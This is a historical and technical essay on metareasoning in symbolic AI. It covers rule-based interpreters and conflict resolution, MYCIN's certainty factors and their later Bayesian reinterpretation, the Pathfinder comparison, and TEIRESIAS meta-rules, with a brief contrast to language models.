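# Metareasoning in symbolic AI: what was tried, why it lost ground, and what recurs in language models

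## What metareasoning means and how rule-based programs worked

Metareasoning is reasoning about reasoning. In artificial intelligence, it means a program monitoring or controlling its own problem solving, such as by choosing its next step, estimating how reliable a conclusion is, or detecting that it is stuck. From the early 1970s, researchers tried to build these processes into symbolic AI programs, which manipulate knowledge that people have written down as explicit symbols and rules. Metareasoning mechanisms were a prominent research topic in the 1980s but are marginal now, and the best-known AI systems learn from data instead.

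### Object level and meta level

Object-level reasoning is reasoning about the task itself, as when a mechanic infers from dead headlights that a car's battery is flat. The mechanic reasons at the meta level, about that reasoning, when deciding to check the electrics before the fuel line because the electrical checks are quicker. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), a study of how people judge and manage their own memory, took the two terms from the mathematician David Hilbert, who wrote of metamathematics, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wrote of metalanguage. In *Metareasoning*, Cox and Raja add a ground level below the object level, where actions change the world (here, the car and the wrench). Object-level reasoning selects those actions, while metareasoning selects which reasoning to do and how much of it.

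Metareasoning consists of monitoring and control, which Nelson and Narens define by the direction in which information flows. They compare the two to listening and speaking through a telephone handset. In monitoring, information passes up from the object level and updates the meta level's model of how the work is going. In control, information passes down and starts, continues or stops a piece of reasoning, or changes how it runs. The object level has no model of the meta level. Either process can exist without the other, since a mechanism may control reasoning without feedback, or monitor everything without being able to change it.

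Inaccurate monitoring can undermine even good control. In an experiment by Nelson and R. Jacob Leonesio, college students studied a list at their own pace and were told to stay on each item until they were sure they would recall it. On the test they recalled 49 percent. Some may have lost patience, but any who followed the instruction stopped because they misjudged what they had learned.

A program's most basic decision of this kind is whether to act or keep thinking. Cox and Raja describe a planner that always has a current best plan. More thought may improve the plan but takes time, so the meta level has to weigh the likely improvement against the delay. They also warn that this weighing itself uses resources and can interfere with the performance it is meant to improve, a problem that matters for much of the later history.

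### A car-repair program in five rules

A production rule is an if-then rule that applies when its conditions match the facts a program currently holds. Davis and King's *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI* traces the idea to the logician Emil Post, who proposed such rules in 1943 as a general model of computation. Such a program has a set of rules, a short-term store of facts that the rules read and change (the working memory), and fixed code that selects a rule and applies it (the interpreter).

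Two groups of researchers adopted the design for different reasons. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon suspected that human problem solving is organized this way, and their followers wrote rule sets to reproduce people's delays and mistakes as well as their answers. The builders of expert systems, programs that apply many hand-written rules drawn from specialists in one field, only wanted correct answers. They liked rules because they could add or fix each rule separately.

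Luger and Stubblefield's *Knowledge Base for simple automotive diagnostic expert system* presents a textbook program for diagnosing cars. Five of its rules, in plain English, show how it works. An engine "turns over" if it spins when the driver turns the key. The number after each rule is its certainty in the textbook, out of 100.

- **Rule 1.** If the car does not start and the engine does not turn over, then the fault is in the starting system (90).
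- **Rule 2.** If the fault is in the starting system and the lights do not come on, then the battery is bad (90).
- **Rule 3.** If the fault is in the starting system and the lights do come on, then the starter motor is bad (50).
- **Rule 4.** If the car does not start, the engine turns over and gas reaches the carburetor, then the fault is in the ignition system (80).
- **Rule 5.** If the fault is in the ignition system and the spark plugs are dirty, then the spark plugs are bad (90).

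The interpreter works in a loop. In OPS5, a rule language from Carnegie Mellon University, it finds every rule whose conditions match working memory, chooses one, and carries out its action, according to the course notes *Production System (OPS-5)*. If no rule matches, the program halts.

Suppose a driver reports that the car does not start, the engine does not turn over and the lights do not come on. Those three facts go into working memory. On the first cycle only Rule 1 matches, and its action adds a fourth fact, that the fault is in the starting system. That fact completes the conditions of Rule 2, so Rule 2 matches on the second cycle. But Rule 1 still matches too, because nothing has removed the facts that triggered it. An interpreter that always took the first matching rule on the list would keep applying Rule 1, adding the same fact each time, and never reach Rule 2's conclusion about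 the battery.

So the program needs a policy for choosing among matching rules, which the literature calls conflict resolution. Davis and King list five policies. The interpreter can follow a fixed order of rules or a fixed order of importance among facts. It can prefer the most specific rule, or consult a network that ranks rules against each other. Or it can go by recency, favoring either the rule it used last or the rule that matches the newest fact. *Conflict resolution*, a page of student notes on production systems, adds refractoriness, under which the interpreter ignores a rule that it has already applied to exactly the same data. Even with the car program's five rules, the choice of policy determines whether the program reaches an answer. It gets to the battery under refractoriness or a preference for the newest fact, but if the interpreter preferred the rule it used last, it would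 pick Rule 1 forever. Specificity doesn't settle the choice because both rules have two conditions.

The run above uses forward chaining, which starts from known facts and applies rules until it reaches a conclusion. Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion and works back through the rules to the facts they need. Run backward, the car program starts with the goal of naming a bad part, which Rule 2 could do. Rule 2 requires a fault in the starting system, so the program goes to Rule 1 and only then prompts the driver for information. *An Overview of Expert Systems* (Gevarter, 1982), a survey for NASA, identified a weakness in each method when the program has no good guidance. Forward chaining derives every conclusion it can, whether or not it is needed. Backward chaining works poorly on goals that need several interacting conditions to hold at once, because the number of combinations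 to search can explode.

### What the rules leave open

A builder can trace every path through five rules by hand, but most real systems had hundreds, according to the researcher Richard Duda, whom Gevarter quotes. Builders usually got the rules from weeks or months of interviews with experts. With that many rules, a person or part of the program has to decide which rule to try next, how confident to be in the conclusion, and whether the rules fit the case at all.

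If the builder had put Rule 5 at the top of the list and the gas condition first in Rule 4, the program, chaining backward, would start with the spark plugs, step back to the ignition system, and ask a driver with a flat battery to look inside the carburetor. It would still get to the battery eventually, but it lacks the knowledge that asking whether the engine turns over takes little effort and rules out half the list. That knowledge is about the rules and the questions, not about cars.

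A plain rule-based program has no separate place for such knowledge. Some of it is in the order of the rules and their conditions, and some is in the interpreter's fixed policy, which in Nelson and Narens's terms is control with very little monitoring. Builders also put some of it into the rules themselves. Davis and King describe examples in MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on infections. These rules had roughly the form "if A seems true and B seems true, that is more evidence for A." The first condition, which looks redundant, kept the program from asking about B, a very rare finding, unless A was already suspected. This spared doctors some strange questions but made the rule harder to understand as medicine. Blackboard systems, in which independent modules read and post partial solutions in a shared store, also had to choose what to run next, but they chose among whole modules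 rather than rules.

Another difficulty is how to combine the certainty numbers. Rules 1 and 2 each have a certainty of 90, and together they lead to the conclusion that the battery is bad. Multiplying the two numbers gives that conclusion a certainty of 81, while taking the lower one gives 90. Gevarter explains that expert systems combined such values into one for the final solution, but the five rules don't specify a formula. The problem is harder if the driver is unsure whether the lights came on, or if two rules support the same part on overlapping evidence. MYCIN's certainty factors, on a scale from -1 to 1, were an early and influential attempt at an answer. The combined number also affects control. If the lights do come on, Rules 1 and 3 point to the starter motor, and multiplication gives only 45. The garage must then decide whether to order a new starter or keep asking questions.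 This is Cox and Raja's choice between acting and thinking, and a program cannot make it well if the 45 has no clear meaning.

Some cases fall outside the rules. When a car's tank is empty, the engine turns over but the car does not start, and no gas reaches the carburetor. No rule matches, so the program halts. It also halts after a successful diagnosis, once no rule can add anything new, so the halt alone does not show whether the program has finished the job or lacks a rule. A builder could have the program print a message that the case lies outside its rules whenever it stops without naming a part. That would be a very small piece of monitoring, and it would work for the empty tank.

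It would not work for a seized engine. The car does not start, the engine does not turn over and the lights come on, so Rules 1 and 3 both match and the program recommends a new starter motor. The interpreter detects no error. Rule 3's low certainty does not help either, because it reflects a general doubt about that inference and is the same for every car with those symptoms, seized or not. I expect this to be the more damaging kind of failure in practice, since the user gets an answer that looks like all the others.

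Gevarter reported that most expert systems showed "fragile behavior at the boundaries of their capabilities," and that even some of the best occasionally gave wrong answers. Soar, a rule-based architecture that dates from 1983, addressed a narrower weakness. Whenever its knowledge did not determine the next choice, it treated that choice as a new problem to solve.

### Rules that a program can read

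Symbolic programs had one large advantage for this kind of work, which was that they stored knowledge in a form that another part of the same program could inspect. The simplest use was explanation. *Strong Method Problem Solving*, a set of lecture notes with a similar car program, includes a sample session in which the program asks whether the engine will turn over and the user types "why." The program prints what it has established so far and the rule it is trying to complete. When the user asks how it concluded that the engine is getting gas, it prints the rule it used and the two facts the user supplied.

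MYCIN also inspected its rules to avoid unnecessary work. Working through a rule's conditions could set off a long chain of questions, so MYCIN first checked whether any of them was already known to be false. In the car program, once the driver has said that the engine does not turn over, the same check would discard Rule 4 without anyone having to check the carburetor. It would not help with the badly ordered list described earlier, because there the carburetor question comes before anyone has mentioned the engine. Davis and King saw that a program could also inspect its rules automatically to find ones that contradict each other or that a more general rule makes redundant.

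A program made of readable rules could still be hard to follow. Davis and King illustrate this with a program by Donald Waterman that adds single digits. An ordinary procedure for the task takes five short lines. Waterman's program also starts with five rules, but it writes new ones as it runs, and after adding 4 and 2 it has seven more. Each rule is easy to read, but to follow the program a reader has to keep all of working memory in mind and scan every rule at each cycle. Davis and King concluded that it is easier to tell from reading such a program what knowledge it may contain than how it behaves.

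A language model learns to predict text by training on very large collections of it. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, and whatever the model has learned about flat batteries is spread across them, so there is no Rule 2 to print, correct or delete. The model can write a sentence much like Rule 2 when asked, but it generates that sentence from the weights and doesn't use a stored copy of it to make diagnoses. Neither a person nor the model can simply look through the weights for a missing rule about seized engines.

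In 1982, Gevarter called expert systems probably the "hottest" topic in AI, listed "meta reasoning" among the techniques for building them, and put US government spending on them at about $10 million a year. But Randall Davis, speaking at a 1981 conference, counted only four systems that routinely solved difficult problems, and said that none had yet completed all seven stages of development, from design to release. When Cox and Raja wrote about metareasoning in the following century, they described "renewed interest in an old idea." The historical question is what the programs built in between achieved, and whether they stalled because metareasoning itself failed, because it took more effort than it saved, or because the hand-written rules it depended on fell out of use.

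## MYCIN's certainty factors, 1972 to 1992

MYCIN, a Stanford program begun in 1972, advised doctors on infections. Few of its rules were certain, so it had to track the certainty of each conclusion. It used a patient's history and test results to recommend whether to treat and with which drugs, often before a laboratory had identified the organism. It first covered bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) and later meningitis, and it grew from about 200 rules in 1975 to about 500.

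*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports that the doctors who supplied MYCIN's rules used words such as "suggests" and "lends credence to." DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program that worked out chemical structures, used yes-or-no rules, nested so that contradictory evidence never came up. Nobody found such an arrangement for infections, so each rule needed a strength, and the program needed a way to combine the strengths for and against a diagnosis.

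The team first planned to combine probabilities using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Most medical diagnosis programs of the time did this. The inputs, which include the probability of each disease before any tests and the probability of each finding given each disease, were hard to get. Adams (1976) wrote in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* that the data were usually too thin, and that realistic applications needed an unmanageable number of estimates even assuming that findings were independent. Adams also thought that most physicians would rather rate how strongly a finding tends to prove or disprove a disease than estimate a ratio of probabilities. In 1975, two members of the MYCIN team, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, published a scheme that needed only one number per rule.

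### How the numbers worked

Shortliffe and Buchanan built that number, the certainty factor (CF), from two others. The measure of belief (MB) is the share of the remaining doubt about a hypothesis that a piece of evidence removes. The measure of disbelief (MD) is the share of the existing belief that it removes. If P(h) is the probability of hypothesis h before the evidence and P(h|e) is its probability afterward, then:

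- MB = [P(h|e) − P(h)] / [1 − P(h)] if the evidence raises the probability, and 0 otherwise
- MD = [P(h) − P(h|e)] / P(h) if the evidence lowers the probability, and 0 otherwise
- CF = MB − MD

Suppose a finding raises the probability of a disease from 0.4 to 0.82. That rise of 0.42 is 70% of the largest possible rise, 0.6, so MB is 0.7, MD is 0 and the certainty factor is 0.7. Certainty factors range from −1, when the evidence disproves the hypothesis, to 1, when it proves it. Rule writers rarely did this calculation. A few factors, such as those linking the cause of meningitis to the patient's age, came from published statistics, but most were an expert's judgment.

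A certainty factor therefore measures a change in belief, but people often mistook it for a level of belief. The two are nearly equal when a disease starts out rare, which added to the confusion. A rule that supports a disease with a factor of 0.7 also adds nothing to the disbelief in it, whereas a 0.7 probability that the disease is present implies a 0.3 probability that it is absent.

When two rules support the same hypothesis with factors x and y, MYCIN combines them as x + y(1 − x). With factors of 0.6 and 0.4, the first rule removes 60 percent of the doubt and leaves 0.4. The second removes 40 percent of that, or 0.16, so the combined factor is 0.76. The order of the rules does not affect the result.

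MYCIN also had a formula for chains of rules, which the car-repair program lacked. It gave a rule's premise the certainty of its least certain condition, then multiplied that by the rule's own certainty factor.

### The 0.2 threshold and a repair

Many of MYCIN's rule conditions counted as true only if their certainty factor was above 0.2. The team added this cutoff to save effort. Without it, MYCIN would have checked a rule's other conditions even when the evidence for the first was very weak, perhaps asking the doctor a string of questions to reach a conclusion that could hardly matter. This is a simple case of monitoring guiding control, since an estimate of certainty determined which reasoning the program did.

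Jerry Wallis, another Stanford researcher, later extended the idea with a program that multiplied the factors along a line of reasoning before following it. If three rules in a row have factors of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7, the conclusion can reach only 0.196 even when the starting fact is certain. That is below the threshold, so asking questions to establish the fact is pointless. The MYCIN team also considered letting individual rules or meta-rules (rules about other rules) adjust the threshold, but never built this.

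The threshold made a flaw in the original arithmetic much worse. At first MYCIN kept separate totals for belief and disbelief and subtracted one from the other. Eight or nine supporting rules with factors between 0.4 and 0.8 bring the belief total to about 0.999. A single opposing rule with a strength of 0.8 then lowers the result to about 0.199, just under the threshold, so MYCIN would treat the hypothesis as unknown despite all the rules supporting it. The team found that this occasionally led to wrong conclusions.

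Bill van Melle, a member of the project, redefined the calculation, and the new version came into use in about 1977. For two factors of opposite sign it is:

CF = (x + y) / (1 − the smaller of |x| and |y|)

The same evidence now gives 0.199 / 0.2, or 0.995. Nearly equal evidence for and against a hypothesis still almost cancels out, since 0.55 and −0.5 give 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.1. Subtraction alone failed because it treated 0.9 and 0.999 as close together, although 0.999 leaves only a hundredth as much doubt. The new formula also let MYCIN store one running number per hypothesis instead of two.

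The team did not fix other oddities. Weak evidence adds up quickly under the combining rule, so ten rules with factors of only 0.2 give a combined factor of 0.89. The team noted that some fields would need a damped version of the rule, but said the problem never became serious for infections.

### How good the advice was and how much the numbers mattered

Two early evaluations on bacteremia cases each found that experts approved of about 75 percent of MYCIN's advice. *The Problem of Evaluation* explains why the team was unsure how to interpret this result. The experts knew they were judging a computer, which seemed to make them stricter, and nobody knew what score a human specialist would have received.

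Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, fixed both problems with a blinded design. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial case. Five Stanford infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries that the team used to run MYCIN. MYCIN's prescription and the treatment the patient had actually received brought the total to ten per case. Eight specialists from outside Stanford then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a program was involved.

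The evaluators rated MYCIN's prescription acceptable in 52 of 80 judgments, or 65 percent. The faculty averaged 55.5 percent and ranged from 42.5 to 62.5. The fellow got 60 percent, the actual treatment 57.5, the resident 45 and the student 30. MYCIN, three of the faculty and the treating doctors covered every treatable organism, though the treating doctors did so partly by prescribing several broad-spectrum drugs at once.

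The differences among the ten prescribers were statistically significant overall, but MYCIN led the best faculty member by two ratings out of 80. The evaluation used only ten cases, all on paper, so the safest reading is that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the specialists. That was still a striking result for a program of a few hundred rules, but it doesn't show whether the medical rules or the certainty factors were responsible.

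Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper tested this in 1979 by rounding every rule's factor to a coarser scale than MYCIN's, which had 1,000 steps for positive factors. They reran the same ten meningitis cases and checked whether the list of suspected organisms or the recommended therapy changed.

| Steps on the scale | Cases (of 10) with therapy unchanged | Cases (of 10) with organism list unchanged |
|---|---|---|
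| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 |

Seven of the ten patients would have received the same drugs even on the two-step scale, where a supporting factor could only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

So the exact numbers mattered little. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives several reasons. MYCIN's chains of inference were short, and often only one rule bore on a conclusion, so the program seldom used the combining formula. One drug also covers many organisms, so the therapy could stay the same when the list of suspected organisms changed. The rough distinction between strong and weak evidence probably did matter, though. The most common factors short of certainty were 0.8 and 0.2, and scales of ten or five steps leave both unchanged, so the top two rows of the table are weaker evidence than they look. Rounding to the two-step scale turns 0.8 into 1 and 0.2 into 0,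 and it changed the organism list in nine cases.

Small changes to the factors also mattered more near the 0.2 threshold, as the team had found while writing the meningitis rules. Victor Yu gave many of these rules factors of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15, so that small clues would add up until they crossed 0.2. In e-mails from February 1976, Clancey reported that changing factors by as much as 0.2 did not affect performance as long as they stayed above 0.2, but he worried about the range below. There, a small change could determine whether another rule ran, and no expert had looked at every combination of clues that might add up. Jan Aikins asked whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without hurting the rest of Yu's system.

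Neither experiment measured calibration, meaning whether conclusions with high factors were right more often than conclusions with low ones. Calibration would have been hard to measure, because a factor combined probability with how dangerous it would be to miss the disease. For example, the rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burn patients because it is often fatal and resists common antibiotics. A factor of 0.2 might also mean either a weak link that the expert was sure of or a link that the expert was only 20 percent sure existed.

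### The assumptions in the arithmetic

Adams showed that Shortliffe and Buchanan had reinvented much of the probability theory they were trying to avoid. He derived the rule x + y(1 − x) from ordinary probability by assuming that the pieces of evidence are independent both among patients with the disease and in the population as a whole. This is a strong assumption, because a disease that produces two signs will usually make them occur together in the population.

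This assumption limits the numbers an expert can give. Suppose one patient in 11 has a disease, and one finding supports it with a measure of belief of 0.7. A second independent finding can then have a measure of at most about 0.04, because a higher value would push the combined probability above 1. MYCIN did not warn rule writers about this limit.

Adams also found that certainty factors can rank diseases in the wrong order. If evidence raises one disease from a probability of 0.8 to 0.9 and another from 0.2 to 0.8, the first is still more likely, but its factor is 0.5 and the second's is 0.75, because the second's probability rose more. The MYCIN team replied that organisms all start with low probabilities, which makes the problem small for MYCIN's main task. It conceded that this does not hold for the yes-or-no questions that the program handled with the same formulas.

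A decade later, Heckerman (1986), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, pointed out that the original definition contradicts the combining rule. If the initial probability is 0.4 and a factor of 0.7 is followed by one of −0.5, then by the definition the probability rises to 0.82 and falls to 0.41. In the opposite order, it falls to 0.2 and rises to 0.76. MYCIN's combining rule gives the same result in either order, as it should.

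Heckerman dropped the definition, kept the properties that Shortliffe and Buchanan had wanted, and looked for a quantity in probability theory that has them. The likelihood ratio, usually written λ, has these properties. It is the probability of a finding in patients with the disease divided by its probability in patients without it. A λ of 2.5 means that the finding is two and a half times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. Under Bayes' theorem, a finding multiplies the odds of the disease by its λ, and two suitably independent findings multiply the odds by both ratios.

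There are infinitely many ways to squeeze λ onto a scale from −1 to 1. One of them reproduces MYCIN's arithmetic exactly:

- CF = 1 − 1/λ for supporting evidence (λ of 1 or more)
- CF = λ − 1 for opposing evidence (λ below 1)

To derive the combining rule, let two supporting findings have factors x = 1 − 1/λ₁ and y = 1 − 1/λ₂. The combined likelihood ratio is λ₁λ₂, so the combined factor is 1 − 1/(λ₁λ₂). Since 1 − x = 1/λ₁ and 1 − y = 1/λ₂, this equals 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), or x + y(1 − x). In the earlier example, the factors 0.6 and 0.4 correspond to likelihood ratios of 2.5 and about 1.67. Their product is about 4.17, which gives a combined factor of about 1 − 1/4.17, or 0.76.

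The same interpretation applies to van Melle's revised formula. A certainty factor of 0.999 is a likelihood ratio of 1,000, and −0.8 is a ratio of 0.2. Their product is 200, which converts back to a certainty factor of 0.995. Van Melle changed the formula because the old one gave silly answers, and the new one turned out to be what Bayes' theorem requires.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the findings are conditionally independent. Among patients with the disease, one finding must carry no information about the other, and the same must be true among patients without it. This assumption is weaker than the one in Adams's derivation, but rules easily violate it. Suppose one stain result triggers two rules, each supporting the same organism with a factor of 0.6. MYCIN combines them into 0.84, but the second rule adds no information, so the answer should still be 0.6. If the organism had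 a prior probability of 0.2, the stain should raise it to about 0.38, but counting the stain twice raises it to 0.61.

MYCIN's rule format encouraged something close to this. A rule could not have the basic form "if A or B or C, then D," so rule writers usually split it into three. When A, B and C all held, the program combined the three rules' certainty factors, and the result could be far from what the expert would have given the single rule. Three factors of 0.6, for example, would combine to 0.94. The team knew about the problem but never changed the format, because "a clear need never arose."

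Heckerman also found that the independence assumptions generally fail when a program must choose among three or more mutually exclusive diagnoses. The model further requires the network of inferences to be a tree, in which no finding reaches a conclusion by two routes, and MYCIN's network was not a tree. An earlier version of the work, *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985), states that the model's assumptions "are rarely true in practical applications."

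The formula for chains of rules has no probabilistic interpretation. Heckerman gives the example of a rule that extroverts are more likely to do social work. If someone's love of solo backpacking counts against their being an extrovert, it should also count somewhat against their doing social work. MYCIN's formula gives zero for social work because it passes on only positive support.

It is also unclear what an expert means by a certainty factor of 0.6. This is a likelihood ratio of 2.5 on the scale that matches MYCIN's arithmetic, but 4 on another scale that Heckerman considered, which satisfies the same requirements. The developers of early versions of MYCIN asked their experts vague questions, such as how strongly a finding confirms a disease, so the answers don't show which scale the experts meant.

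### The defense, and the move to belief networks

MYCIN's developers accepted most of Adams's objections. Shortliffe had made several of the same points in an internal memo of January 1976, before Adams's paper appeared in print, and had outlined five alternative models. The team adopted none of them, partly for lack of time but mainly because the program was already performing well. Some members preferred one number per rule to a sounder system that required two or more. Adams agreed that MYCIN worked despite the objections, probably because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, but expected the model to do worse in many other fields.

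This holds up well as a defense of MYCIN. The program had to find drugs that covered a group of likely organisms and did not have to name the single most likely one, and the coarsening test suggests that it could tolerate considerable error in its numbers. But builders of other systems took the formulas without the conditions that made them safe. According to Heckerman's encyclopedia entry *The Certainty-Factor Model* (1992), the formulas became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems.

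It was unclear whether a better method would improve a large working system. At the first three workshops on uncertainty held by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, one or more researchers argued that the choice of method made no real difference. Work on Pathfinder, an expert system that helped pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases, gave Heckerman reason to doubt this. The developers once switched the program to a simple form of Bayes' theorem without telling the expert who was testing it. After a few cases the expert exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

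Heckerman (1988), in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, followed this up with a proper experiment. Pathfinder covered 51 diseases and more than 130 features. All three methods used the same probabilities, supplied by the same expert:

- **Simple Bayes** applied Bayes' theorem on the assumption that features are independent within each disease.
- **Odds-likelihood** multiplied likelihood ratios, as in Heckerman's reading of certainty factors, and then rescaled the results to add up to one.
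- **Naive Dempster–Shafer**, loosely inspired by a rival theory of belief, used exactly MYCIN's formula for combining positive evidence.

A pathology resident examined 26 biopsies under the microscope and recorded the features. Heckerman dropped two cases. In both, the expert found the observations confusing and two of the methods gave every disease a belief of zero. Judged by the expert's own probabilities and preferences, simple Bayes and odds-likelihood each reached the best diagnosis in 17 of the remaining 24 cases, and naive Dempster–Shafer did so in 12. Based on how the expert valued the errors, using naive Dempster–Shafer instead of simple Bayes was as bad for the average patient as an extra 1-in-100 risk of death.

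The choice of method mattered here, but the result is weaker evidence against certainty factors than it first appears. Odds-likelihood, a close relative, tied with simple Bayes on diagnoses. The expert rated simple Bayes's probabilities as more accurate, but the evidence for that difference was weak (a significance level of 0.07). The method with MYCIN's exact formula also had the wrong inputs. It used the probability of a disease given each finding, which is a level of belief, but the formula needs a change in belief. Certainty factors had made the two easy to confuse from the start. With these inputs, a disease with a starting probability of 0.3 would rise to 0.83, before rescaling, after five unrelated findings.

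The difference probably showed up in Pathfinder because each of its diseases involved many findings, so the program constantly had to combine numbers, which MYCIN seldom had to do. Heckerman cautioned against extending the result to other fields, and the expert who judged the output had also supplied the probabilities.

Simple Bayes also assumes independence, and belief networks improved on it by dropping that assumption where it is false. A belief network is a diagram in which each point is an uncertain fact and arrows show which facts depend directly on which others. Each point has a table of probabilities. A stain result appears only once, however many conclusions it bears on, and the calculation follows the arrows, so it doesn't count the result twice.

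Probabilistic methods need more numbers. Even simple Bayes, which needs at least one probability for each pair of feature and disease, required over 6,600 for Pathfinder. The need for so many probabilities had put the MYCIN team off in the 1970s, but Pathfinder's expert provided the full set and later went through it all again, paying special attention to unlikely events. Heckerman's *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (1991) traces the project from a rule-based first version, through trials of certainty factors and the other methods, to a fourth version built on new network representations.

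In 1992 Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani described Pathfinder, in *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, as one of a growing number of expert systems based on probability and decision theory. The same year Heckerman and Shortliffe, who had helped invent certainty factors, wrote *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*. The paper set out the limits of certainty factors and recommended belief networks as a promising way to build practical expert systems.

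## TEIRESIAS and rules about rules, 1976 to 1986

Certainty factors had little effect on which rule MYCIN tried next. For each goal, such as identifying an organism, the program retrieved every rule that could reach a conclusion about it and tried them in turn. Because the rules were uncertain, it usually kept going after one succeeded, to collect the rest of the evidence. This was practical with a few hundred rules. Randall Davis, who worked on MYCIN at Stanford and later moved to MIT, wanted a method that would still work with far more.

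Davis built TEIRESIAS, a companion program that helped experts correct and extend systems like MYCIN. It summarized what typical rules looked like so that it could flag unusual new ones. It also let people write rules about other rules, which Davis called meta-rules.

### When too many rules apply

Davis (1980), in *Meta-Rules*, defined saturation as a program retrieving so many applicable rules that trying them all without guidance is unrealistic. He thought large AI programs could hardly avoid it, because the problems they work on seldom have a fixed sequence of steps, so several rules usually apply at once, and because good performance seemed to require a great deal of knowledge. Builders could narrow each rule's conditions so that fewer rules would match, but they add rules one at a time and would have to compare each new rule in detail with all the others to keep the conditions narrow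 enough.

More speed would not always help either. From the rule that every human's mother is human, a program can derive true conclusions about John's ancestors forever without getting closer to its goal. Davis also cited a chess program by Wilkins that used knowledge of the game to find moves as many as 19 plies deep (a ply is one move by one player). It found one move after examining 109 positions, and Wilkins estimated that some of the best programs that relied on search would have needed to examine about 10¹⁴ to find it.

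Davis divided the use of knowledge into three stages. In retrieval, the program collects the rules that bear on its current goal. In refinement, it removes some of them or changes their order. In execution, it applies the rest. The conflict-resolution policies of earlier rule-based programs did some refinement, but each was a single general policy built into the interpreter. MYCIN's checks for pointless questions had a similar drawback. According to *Additional Knowledge Structures*, a chapter on the MYCIN project, they were written into the interpreter's code, where neither users nor other parts of the program could examine them. A meta-rule is a separate piece of text attached to a particular goal, and it takes no computation while the program works on other goals.

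### How a meta-rule reorders the list

Davis explained the method with a stock market adviser, which he created by swapping words in MYCIN's rules (*E. coli* became AT&T). Three of its rules, with their certainty factors, are:

- **Rule 27.** If the investment is long-term and should be low-risk, and the economy is heading for a recession, then choose Pacific Gas and Electric (0.7).
- **Rule 76.** If the investment is short-term and should be high-risk, and the area is gambling, then choose Bally (0.6).
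- **Rule 42.** If the investment is short-term, the area is food service and the company should be small, then choose Wendy's (0.5).

One meta-rule concerns the index of leading economic indicators, which tends to rise when the economy is healthy. Under this meta-rule, if the index has climbed steadily for several months, any rule whose conditions mention a coming recession is probably not useful (0.7). Suppose the index has been climbing and these three rules are the only ones about which stock to buy.

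1. The program retrieves Rules 27, 76 and 42, in that order.
2. Before applying them, it looks for meta-rules attached to the same goal and finds the one about the index.
3. It confirms that the index has been rising, then searches the three rules for any condition about a recession. Only Rule 27 has one.
4. The meta-rule gives Rule 27 a usefulness of −0.7. The other two rules have no rating, which counts as 0.
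5. The program sorts the list by usefulness, so the order becomes 76, 42, 27.
6. It applies the rules in the new order.

The same interpreter and certainty arithmetic handled both meta-rules and rules about stocks. Meta-rules could therefore have meta-rules of their own, and TEIRESIAS allowed any number of levels, but Davis found no examples above the first.

Detecting a recession may take a lot of computation, so delaying Rule 27 saves work if the program finds a good enough answer first or runs out of time. A program that searches exhaustively, as MYCIN did, will get to Rule 27 anyway unless an earlier rule establishes the answer with certainty. Davis argued that reordering was still worthwhile in that case because the program would appear more rational if it tried the more likely lines of reasoning first.

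The program deletes a rule from the list only if its usefulness is exactly −1, which requires a meta-rule with a completely certain conclusion. Weaker judgments never add up to −1, however many there are. Davis and Buchanan's *Meta-Level Knowledge* gives four meta-rules for MYCIN itself, and only one could delete rules. When a culture came from a nonsterile source, it removed rules that identify the organism by comparing it with earlier ones. The other three changed the order of the rules, for example by putting those about positive cultures before those about negative ones.

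Meta-rules can also conflict. The meta-rule in Davis's second investment example puts rules that mention low risk before rules that mention high risk if the client is over 60 (0.8). For a client of 65 in a rising economy, it moves Rule 27 ahead of Rule 76, while the meta-rule about the index moves Rule 27 behind Rule 76. Davis's sorting procedure puts one rule before another if an ordering requires it or if the first rule has higher usefulness, which does not settle which of these two rules should go first.

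### Usefulness and validity

The builder could have left out the meta-rule and added a condition to Rule 27 that the index has not been rising. But then Rule 27 could never succeed while the index was rising, even if a recession was on the way. A rising index makes a recession unlikely, so checking for one is a poor use of effort, but it does not make the advice about Pacific Gas and Electric wrong when there is a recession. Davis called whether a rule is worth trying a matter of utility, and whether its advice is correct a matter of validity.

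His medical example is a ten-year-old with sudden stomach pain, nausea and vomiting. The cause might be acute intermittent porphyria, a metabolic disorder that is rare in children and takes a lot of work to diagnose. A physician would look into appendicitis first and come back to porphyria if necessary. A rule for porphyria that excluded children would make it impossible to come back to that diagnosis.

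The distinction works well when a meta-rule reorders rules but fails when it deletes one. A deleted rule cannot contribute to the answer, even if it is valid, so whoever writes a meta-rule that deletes rules has to be as sure of it as of any medical rule.

### Finding rules by what they contain

The meta-rule about the index describes a kind of rule rather than naming Rule 27, and the program finds the rules that match by reading their conditions. Davis called this content reference. It was possible because the rules were in a standard format, and each function used in them had a template showing where to find its parts.

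If meta-rules listed other rules by name, a builder who edited Rule 27 would have to check every meta-rule that named it and every one that might now need to. Adding a meta-rule would mean going through all the existing rules. Attaching descriptive labels to the rules reduces this work until someone needs a new label and has to add it to every rule. Names and labels can also become wrong after an edit, because nothing connects them to what the rule does. With content reference, a builder who wants the program to try short rules first only has to write a function that counts a rule's conditions.

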